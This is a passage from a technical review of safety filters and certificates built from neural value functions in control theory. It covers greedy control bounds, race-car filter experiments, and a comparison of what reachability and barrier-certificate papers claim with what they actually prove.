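Under greedy control, $W$ falls at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_2$, by the earlier argument along the greedy trajectory. The threshold $\theta$ falls at exactly $\varepsilon_2$, so $W - \theta$ never decreases, and it never exceeds the margin. The filter can therefore leave the controller's input unchanged while $W > \theta$, apply the greedy control when $W$ reaches $\theta$, and keep the constraint satisfied until time $T$, when the guarantee ends. With the accuracy certified in CARe, the threshold would start at 0.243 and fall to 0.012 over one time unit.

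A residual estimated from samples doesn't give the same protection. Givens and colleagues sample 200,000 random pairs of states and times to find a $\delta$ such that, with 99.9% confidence, the violation is below $\delta$ on 99% of the sampled distribution. They use $\delta T$ as a threshold but state that the result is not a formal certificate. Their network violated the one-sided conditions on 1% to 3% of the samples, compared with 25% to 52% for DeepReach and another method. The remaining states can matter to a filter far more than their share of the volume suggests, because a controller can keep returning to the same ones. The rippled function, for example, holds the car at a single speed.

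### Greedy control in discrete time

In discrete time, the greedy control can compare the values of $W$ at possible successors instead of using the gradient. An error bound to $V^*$ then gives some protection, but only for a limited number of steps. Let $|W - V^*| \le \varepsilon$, let $\hat u$ be the action whose successor has the largest $W$, and let $u^*$ be the best action for $V^*$. Then

$$V^*(f(x,\hat u)) \ge W(f(x,\hat u)) - \varepsilon \ge W(f(x,u^*)) - \varepsilon \ge V^*(f(x,u^*)) - 2\varepsilon \ge V^*(x) - 2\varepsilon.$$

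The loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ per step, because $W$ may be too high by $\varepsilon$ at a bad successor and too low by $\varepsilon$ at the best one. From a state with $W = w$, the true value is at least $w - \varepsilon$, so the constraint holds for at least $(w-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$ steps, rounded down. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $w = 0.5$, that is 24 steps.

Those 24 steps last 2.4 time units if each step takes 0.1, but only 0.024 if each takes 0.001. Shorter steps thus weaken the guarantee, and the rippled function shows why. In a step of 0.1, the car can change its speed by more than three ripples, so the comparison includes the real benefit of braking. With steps of 0.001, the comparison covers only the nearest peak of the ripple, and the car gets stuck as it does in continuous time.

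### The filter on a model race car

Clement and colleagues tested their lookahead filter on the one-tenth-scale race car. The state in their verified model is the car's sideways offset from a planned path, its heading error and the free room on each side. Each step covers 5 centimetres of the path, and steering is the only control. The nominal controller follows paths from a planner that avoids obstacles, and the backup policy steers towards the middle of the free corridor.

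They first ran the filter in a physics simulator with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and disturbances in the perceived corridor and heading. To allow for the delay, the filter predicts where the car will be when a new command takes effect, and checks the action from that state. The car brakes if the predicted state lies outside the claimed region or if the car exceeds its operating limits. They ran each controller five times with random obstacle positions. The table gives means and standard deviations, and negative clearance indicates a collision.

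| Controller | Runs with a collision | Interventions (%) | Smallest clearance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | 5 of 5 | 0 | −0.067 ± 0.037 |
| Backup policy alone | 4 of 5 | 100 | −0.041 ± 0.056 |
| Nominal controller with filter | 0 of 5 | 58.2 ± 26.0 | 0.679 ± 0.677 |

The filtered car did much better than either controller alone, but five runs are too few to show that the failure rate is low. Even a filter that fails in 45% of runs would have a 5% chance of completing five without a collision. The filter also did a large part of the driving, replacing the nominal action more than half the time.

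Clement and colleagues then tested the same certificate on the physical car, on a track they had not used before. Without obstacles, the car stayed close to the planned path. In another run, it steered around six obstacles, passing some on the left and some on the right. These runs show that the filter works fast enough on real hardware, but they include no unfiltered controller for comparison.

### What the backup policy's collisions suggest

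The proof assumes an exact model, which matters mainly for the backup policy. The filter checks nominal actions with separate, known dynamics, but if the verified model is wrong about how the car moves under the backup policy, that policy can take the car out of the region.

The backup policy's four collisions are evidence that the assumptions did not hold in the simulator. The proof applies to any controller, including one that always proposes the backup action, so the backup policy alone should be safe from every state in the claimed region. In each run with a collision, the car either started outside the region or did not move as the model predicted.

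The constant corridor is a plausible cause of the collisions, which Clement and colleagues don't explain. The verified model keeps the free room on each side fixed, but on a track it shrinks when the next obstacle comes up. In the example of the car and the wall, with half-strength braking as the backup policy, a car at gap 4.5 and speed 2 is safe, with $W = p - v^2 = 0.5$. If a new obstacle appears 1 unit in front of the wall, the gap drops to 3.5 and $W$ to $-0.5$. Under the backup policy the car now hits the obstacle, although full braking would stop it in time.

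The race car's emergency braking may have prevented this type of collision. The braking isn't part of the proof, and the verified model can't represent it because the model doesn't include speed and measures progress only by distance. The collision-free runs are therefore evidence for the combination of planner, filter and emergency brake. A test with the emergency brake but without the certificate would show how much the certificate contributes.

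One remedy is to treat the changing corridor as a disturbance in the verified model and prove invariance for every change possible at the next step. This requires a limit on how suddenly obstacles can appear, because no certificate can guarantee safety if one can appear directly in front of a moving car.

In their 2017 framework, Fisac and colleagues instead monitor the model during operation. The greedy control can keep the system in any region where the exact value function is at least some $c \ge 0$, and they prove that this requires the assumed limits on the disturbance to be correct only on the region's edge. The filter compares the machine's motion with the model's predictions and intervenes earlier if confidence in the model drops. They tested this on a small quadrotor learning to fly close to the ground. When they switched on a fan that the model did not include, the filter detected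 the discrepancy and kept the quadrotor out of the affected area.

A certificate that satisfies the one-sided differential inequality supports such a retreat, but an ordinary invariance certificate doesn't, because the region where $W \ge 1$, for example, may not be invariant.

The table gives a sufficient guarantee for each filter, assuming that the model is exact and that the state stays in the verified domain.

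| Filter | Sufficient guarantee | Duration of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead with backup policy $\pi$, accepting $W \ge 0$ | Invariance certificate for $\pi$ | Forever |
| Lookahead with backup policy $\pi$, accepting $W \ge \varepsilon$ | One-sided bound $W - \varepsilon \le V^\pi$ | Forever |
| Derivative constraint with constant $\alpha$ | Constraint satisfaction, and a control that meets the constraint at every state in the claimed region | Forever |
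| Switch to greedy control at $W = 0$ | Constraint satisfaction and the boundary test, for a smooth $W$ with nonzero gradient on the edge | Forever |
| Switch to greedy control at $W = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2(T-t)$ | Certified bounds $\varepsilon_1$ on the end condition and $\varepsilon_2$ on the residual | Until time $T$ |
| Greedy choice among successors, from a state with $W = w$ | Value-error bound $\lvert W - V^*\rvert \le \varepsilon$ | At least $(w-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$ steps, rounded down |

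## What published papers claim and what they prove

Titles and abstracts often don't make clear which guarantee a paper proves. Yang and colleagues call their result a "formally verified neural value function", but their proof covers only the region that the network marks as safe, not the network's values. Other papers' claims of convergence, error bounds or exact verification also need checking against their theorems.

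### Convergence without a number

*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) claims a "uniform convergence guarantee" for DeepReach. It proves that if the training loss tends to zero along a sequence of networks, then their largest error relative to the finite-horizon value function $V$, over all times and all states in a bounded region, also tends to zero. A companion theorem shows that networks with arbitrarily small loss exist if their size is not limited.

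The convergence theorem gives no error bound for a given network, because any network, whatever its error, can be the first member of a convergent sequence.

The loss in the theorem also differs from DeepReach's. Let $h_1$ be the largest mismatch with the margin at the end time, and $h_2$ the largest absolute residual. Hofgard's loss is $L = h_1 + \lambda h_2$ with a fixed weight $\lambda$, while DeepReach averages the mismatch and the absolute residual over samples. The average residual can be tiny even when the error is large, as in the earlier example of a vehicle steering for a narrow gap. The abstract attributes the guarantee to DeepReach as Bansal and Tomlin introduced it, and only the conclusion calls the method a variant.

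Hofgard leaves an explicit rate of convergence to future work, but the shift argument for residual bounds already provides one, bounding the error by $\max\{h_1,h_2\} + h_2(T-t)$. Hofgard's experiments use a horizon of 1 and $\lambda = 150$, so this bound is at most $h_1 + 2h_2$, which is at most the loss $L$. If a verifier proved that the loss was at most 0.01 over a region that the system can't leave, the network would be within 0.01 of $V$ there. But Hofgard estimates the maximum from 65,000 random samples per training step, and the true maximum can be larger.

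The theorem assumes that $V$ has a Lipschitz gradient everywhere. The car's value function does, but a crease violates the assumption. Suppose a vehicle will reach a post at time $T$ and can change its sideways offset $y$ at a speed of up to 1. The post extends 0.5 to each side, so the margin on arrival is $|y| - 0.5$, and only this margin counts. Steering away from the centre line gives

$$V(y,t) = |y| - 0.5 + (T-t).$$

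This function solves $\partial V/\partial t + |\partial V/\partial y| = 0$ and has a crease at $y = 0$. A smooth network close to $V$ must have zero slope in $y$ at some point near the crease, while its value there still falls over time at a rate of about 1. The residual at that point is therefore about $-1$ however accurate the network is, so the loss can't tend to zero.

The false solution for the narrow gap, $-0.5 - |y| + (T-t)$, has a peak where this true solution has a trough. After smoothing, both have a residual of zero outside a thin strip and between $-1$ and 0 inside it. We therefore can't tell the accurate network from the dangerously wrong one by the average or largest residual, and a verifier would return the same valid but loose error bound for both.

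Hofgard's test problem, in which one aircraft has to avoid another, also violates the assumption. At the end time $V$ equals the margin, which is the distance between the aircraft minus a safety distance, so $V$ has a sharp point where the distance is zero. Hofgard nevertheless gives this problem as an example where smoothness is not a concern.

Another assumption is that optimal trajectories never leave the bounded region. Hofgard argues that scaling all states to lie between $-1$ and 1 ensures this, but scaling only changes the units, so two aircraft that fly apart still leave the region.

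The experiments support training on the largest residual. Hofgard took a network that had trained for 100,000 epochs on an averaged loss, which takes about 16 hours, and trained it for another 1,000 epochs, about five minutes, with the largest residual as the loss. The largest error fell noticeably, and the unsafe region came closer to the known solution for aircraft flying towards each other. Hofgard also writes that gradient descent on this new loss will produce networks that converge to $V$. The theorem supports this only if gradient descent drives the loss to zero, and the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

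### An error bound that does not measure the error

According to its abstract, *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* computes "an error bound for the DeepReach solution". This bound is the correction level $\delta$ from the previous section, the highest learned value at which the learned policy fails. It can be much smaller or much larger than the distance between the learned and true value functions.

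For the car, let $W = V^* - 7$. The error is 7 everywhere, but the greedy control still brakes fully. If touching the wall counts as a violation, the unsafe states are those with $W \le -7$. So $\delta = -7$, and the corrected region $\{W > \delta\}$ contains every state with $V^* > 0$.

By contrast, the rippled function $W = V^* + 0.01\sin(200v)$ has an error of at most 0.01 but needs a large correction. Its greedy control can hold the car at a speed of 1.98, so over a horizon of 4 the car can hit the wall from any gap up to 7.92, where $V^* = 5.96$. The correction level is therefore at least 5.95, about 600 times the error.

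$\delta$ measures whether the learned values rank the starting states correctly for the learned policy. For safety this is more useful than an error bound, because it accounts for how the policy behaves. But it doesn't measure how close $W$ is to $V^*$, since multiplying $W$ by 100 changes neither the greedy control nor the corrected region.

The method estimates $\delta$ by simulation:

- Draw $N$ random starting states whose learned value is above the current level, and simulate the learned policy from each.
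- If any of them violate the constraint, raise the level to the highest learned value among the violations and draw a new batch.
- Stop when a batch contains no violation.

If the method stops, then with confidence $1-\beta$ at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining region is unsafe, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + 1\Big).$$

If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of a region were unsafe, the probability that $N$ independent samples all turned out safe would be at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon N}$. The number of simulations needed therefore grows only logarithmically as this probability is made smaller, but each tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ requires ten times as many simulations.

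The method's first test used a car with three state variables that had to avoid a circular obstacle. The network had trained for 8,000 epochs instead of the usual 100,000, to show that the correction also works for a poorly trained network. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, each batch needed 75,683 simulations. The method stopped after four iterations with a level of 0.3728. The paper describes at least 99.9% of the resulting region as "provably safe", but the result doesn't identify which states those are.

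### A probability over starting states

This method shrinks the region whenever a batch contains a violation. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead accept some violations and weaken the guarantee accordingly. They choose a region $S$, usually the states whose learned value is above some level, and draw $N$ independent starting states from it. They then simulate the learned policy from each state and count the number $k$ of runs that violate the constraint before the horizon ends.

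If exactly a fraction $\epsilon$ of $S$ were unsafe, the probability of seeing at most $k$ violations would be

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i}.$$

Lin and Bansal choose $\epsilon$ so that this sum is at most $\beta$. The unsafe fraction of $S$ is then at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$. This $\epsilon$ is the standard exact confidence limit for a proportion.

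They derive the same limit from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a held-out sample to calibrate how often a prediction is right. The conformal version also gives a simpler figure. The probability that a random starting state in $S$ is safe under the learned policy is at least

$$\frac{N-k}{N+1}.$$

Lin and Bansal applied this to three cars that must avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. They found 731 violations in 3,684,118 simulations, so the formula gives 99.980%. The bound that holds with 90% confidence is 99.979%.

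Only the choice of starting states is random, and $k$ varies with it. The network, the policy, the dynamics and $S$ are fixed, so the safe fraction of $S$ is fixed too. The simple formula holds on average over many sets of starting states but can be too optimistic for a particular set. For example, if 2% of $S$ is unsafe and $N = 100$, there is a 13% chance that no sampled state is unsafe, in which case the formula gives 99.0% although only 98% of $S$ is safe. The confidence limit accounts for this sampling variation, so it is the better figure to report for a single experiment.

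Accepting violations can enlarge the region. For the three cars, lowering the required safe fraction from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the region's share of the state space from 0.56 to 0.81, with $\beta = 10^{-16}$ in both cases.

A high safe fraction doesn't imply invariance. The function $p - v^2/4$ assumes half the car's true stopping distance. For approach speeds up to 2 and gaps up to 10, 3.4% of its claimed region is unsafe. Extending the gaps to 3,400 reduces the unsafe share to less than 0.01%, because nearly all the added states are far from the wall. The region would then pass a test for 99.99% safety with enough samples. But a switching filter acts only at the edge of the region, where every state with a positive speed is unsafe.

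The guarantee also holds only up to the end of the time horizon, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work. A high safe fraction does not show that $W$ is close to $V^*$, since $V^* - 7$ and $100V^*$ can both pass with no violations.

Lin and Bansal's results show that ranking states correctly matters more here than learning accurate values. In one task, a rocket with six state variables has to reach a landing zone. Some trajectories left the region used for training. The learned values outside it were wrong, but they still ranked the states correctly, and the policy worked well. Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes raised the verified share of the state space from 0.334 to 0.366. They weighted underestimates a thousandth as much as overestimates, because overestimates cause violations.

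The same retraining helped most in a harder version with no-go zones. The original network had no region that reached 99.99% safety, while the retrained one had a region covering 0.19 of the state space. For the three cars, the fraction covered rose only from 0.782 to 0.8. Retraining moves the network towards the finite-horizon value of the policy that generated the simulations, which need not be close to $V^*$.

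### What samples can establish about shape

A small unsafe fraction can still be a large pocket in high dimensions. If a region has the same volume as a ball of radius $R$ in $n$ dimensions, a spherical pocket of radius $r$ takes up a fraction $(r/R)^n$ of the region. A guarantee that 99.999% of the region is safe therefore allows an unsafe pocket of radius $0.003R$ in two dimensions and $0.28R$ in nine.

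In their July 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues calculate how many samples it takes to rule out such geometric errors in a related problem, recovering the set of states that a system can occupy at time $T$ when it starts in a known initial set. They aim to estimate this set to within Hausdorff distance $r$, using the endpoints of simulated trajectories from random starting states.

Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and let $R$ now describe the volume of the initial set. Two nearby trajectories can move apart by a factor of up to $e^{LT}$, so small gaps between the starting samples can become large gaps at the end. Liu and colleagues prove that if

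$$N < \frac{e^{nLT}R^n}{2^{n+1}\,r^n}\,\ln\frac{1}{2q},$$

then every estimation method fails on some system in their class with a probability greater than $q$.

If $LT = 1$, the target accuracy $r$ is a tenth of $R$, and the allowed failure probability is 5%, the formula requires at least 213 samples in two dimensions, 7.3 million in six, and 18 billion in nine.

The proof uses two initial sets that differ only in small holes. Almost all samples fall where the sets agree, so they don't show which set is the true one. A method that was accurate for both sets could tell them apart, but no method can do this reliably until a sample lands in one of the holes. A better algorithm can't remove this difficulty because it comes from the data.

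Liu and colleagues also prove that a sample size of the same order is enough, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the dimension. The result assumes the earlier regularity conditions on the initial set, sampling density and dynamics. It also requires the estimate to contain all the sampled endpoints without extending too far beyond the true set.

The lower bound applies to independent samples, so choosing starting states adaptively might do better. Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms with four, six and eight state variables, comparing uniform sampling with a method that searches for starting states whose endpoints lie in new places. The search helped, but both methods got worse as the dimension grew. Based on the fitted trends, halving the error in four dimensions takes about 12 times as many uniform samples, or 7 times as many chosen ones. In eight dimensions,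 the factors are about 65 and 23.

The theorems cover systems without a free control, such as a system under a fixed learned policy. They don't cover the set of states reachable under all possible controls, so they don't directly give sample sizes for approximating $K^*$. But Liu and colleagues' earlier point that an approximation can miss little probability and still be far off in places also applies to the statistical checks of DeepReach they discuss in their review of related work.

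Such a check could support a statement about the whole region if someone proved that any unsafe part of $S$ must contain a ball of a known size. It would then be enough to bound the unsafe fraction of $S$ below the fraction that the ball occupies. In nine dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the region's radius has a billionth of the region's volume, so with $\beta = 10^{-16}$ the check would need about 37 billion simulations without a violation. Assuming a minimum size is also difficult to justify, because errors near the edge of a learned region can form arbitrarily thin layers.

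### Exact verification of ReLU barrier functions

Three papers on barrier functions built from ReLU networks prove the deterministic result that the claimed region is invariant. Their conditions involve only the network, the dynamics and sets of safe, unsafe or initial states. The network doesn't have to approximate a value function, so these papers make no claim about value errors.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) check every linear piece of the network that touches the edge of the claimed region. They divide the state space into small boxes and bound the network's values on each one to find the boxes that may contain part of the edge. For each of these boxes, they list the possible on-off patterns of the ReLU units and use linear programs to discard patterns that don't occur on the edge. They then look for counterexamples on each remaining piece and wherever several pieces meet, which is where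 the diamond-shaped region failed.

The control remains free, and Zhang and colleagues convert the question of whether a suitable control exists into an ordinary search for a counterexample. Let the dynamics be $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u$ with control limits $Au \le c$, and let $w$ be the network's gradient on one piece. A standard result on linear inequalities implies that no admissible control keeps $W$ from falling exactly when there is a vector $y \ge 0$ with

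$$y^\top \begin{pmatrix} -w^\top G \\ A \end{pmatrix} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad y^\top \begin{pmatrix} w^\top f \\ c \end{pmatrix} < 0.$$

A solver can therefore search for $x$ and $y$ together. For the car, such a $y$ exists exactly when $-v\,\partial W/\partial p + |\partial W/\partial v| < 0$, which agrees with the earlier formula for the best achievable rate.

In one experiment, a vehicle with three state variables had to avoid an obstacle. The solver dReal rejected a network with 32 neurons because dReal checked only one nominal steering rule. At the reported counterexample, that rule made $W$ fall at a rate of 1.30, but with no steering $W$ would have risen slightly. The method that left the control free accepted the same network.

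The number of pieces limits the method. For a system with two state variables, it verified a single layer of 1,024 neurons in 108 seconds, while dReal didn't finish a layer of 64 neurons within three hours. For a spacecraft with six state variables, verifying three layers of 32 neurons took nearly four hours, about 87% of which went into listing the 207,405 on-off patterns to check. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the search on each piece is generally a non-convex problem, so the proof also depends on a solver that can find its global optimum.

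*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of pieces during training with a penalty similar to the one Yang and colleagues use. It groups states near the edge into clusters and penalises different on-off patterns only within a cluster, so distant parts of the edge can still differ. The verifier moves from each piece to its neighbours along the edge and tries simple sufficient conditions before the exact ones. Any counterexample goes back into the training data. These changes make verification faster, but the guarantee is the same as in the 2023 paper.

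Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, criticise the 2023 method because the number of combinations of pieces it may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of pieces on the edge. They also object that the exact condition contains strict inequalities, which an optimisation solver can't handle. The method therefore has to check a stronger condition, so a region that fails the check may still be invariant.

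Ren and colleagues give a condition that avoids both problems for systems without a control input. The region is invariant if and only if $w \cdot f(x) \ge 0$ on each relevant linear piece's part of the edge, where $w$ is the gradient on that piece. They exclude networks that are zero on a whole area instead of only along the edge. The corners need no separate check because the velocity is continuous, so an inequality that holds along each side also holds where the sides meet. In the diamond example, the control can differ from side to side, so this reasoning fails.

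A failed check now proves that the region isn't invariant, and Ren and colleagues believe their method is the first to do this for ReLU networks. A failed check still doesn't prove that any state in the region is unsafe.

The simpler condition requires a fixed policy under which the state's rate of change is Lipschitz near every state. A policy that brakes a car at half strength until it stops and then releases the brake doesn't qualify, because the car's acceleration jumps when it stops. A designer would have to smooth the policy or leave the control free, as the 2023 method does.

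Ren and colleagues' definition of a certificate also requires the region to contain a given set of initial states. This rules out an empty region but doesn't ensure that the region covers much of $K^*$ beyond those states.

### The claims side by side

The table compares each paper's wording with its main result. The quoted phrases come from titles and abstracts.

| Paper | Phrase used | Object compared with | Result proved | Domain and model | Type |
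|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofgard | "uniform convergence guarantee" | Finite-horizon optimal value | The error tends to zero if the largest residual and end mismatch do | Bounded region that optimal trajectories never leave; known dynamics; smooth value function | Deterministic, without a number |
| *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* | "error bound" | Simulated outcome of the learned policy | At most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the corrected region is unsafe | Sampled region; known dynamics; finite horizon | Probabilistic |
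| Lin and Bansal | "probabilistic safety guarantees" | Simulated outcome of the learned policy | The same, with $k$ violations allowed | Sampled region; known dynamics; finite horizon | Probabilistic |
| Liu and colleagues | "accuracy r in Hausdorff distance" | Set of states reachable at time $T$ | Numbers of samples that are sufficient, and necessary in the worst case | Regular initial set; Lipschitz dynamics without a free control | Probabilistic |
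| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | "exact verification" | Constraint set | The region satisfies the constraint and is control-invariant | Given state space; known dynamics, linear in the control | Deterministic |
| Zhang and colleagues, *SEEV* | "efficient exact verification" | Constraint set | The same | The same | Deterministic |
| Ren and colleagues | "necessary and sufficient condition" | Initial and unsafe sets | A condition that holds exactly when the region is invariant | Known Lipschitz dynamics without a control input | Deterministic |
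| Yang and colleagues | "formally verified neural value function" | Constraint set and one fixed policy | The region satisfies the constraint and is invariant, if the state stays in the box | Box; discrete time; learned models in seven of nine tasks | Deterministic |
| Clement and colleagues | "neural Hamilton-Jacobi safety certificates" | Constraint set and one fixed policy | The same | Box; discrete time; closed-loop model assumed exact | Deterministic |
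| Solanki and colleagues, CARe | "certified approximate reachability" | Finite-horizon optimal value | Value error of at most $\varepsilon$ | Residual checked on a box; bound holds where the system can't reach the edge in time; known dynamics | Deterministic |
| Solanki and colleagues, 2026 | "certifying Hamilton-Jacobi reachability" | Discounted accumulated cost | Value error of at most the residual divided by $\lambda$ | Residual checked on a box; bound also requires control of the error at its edge; known dynamics | Deterministic |
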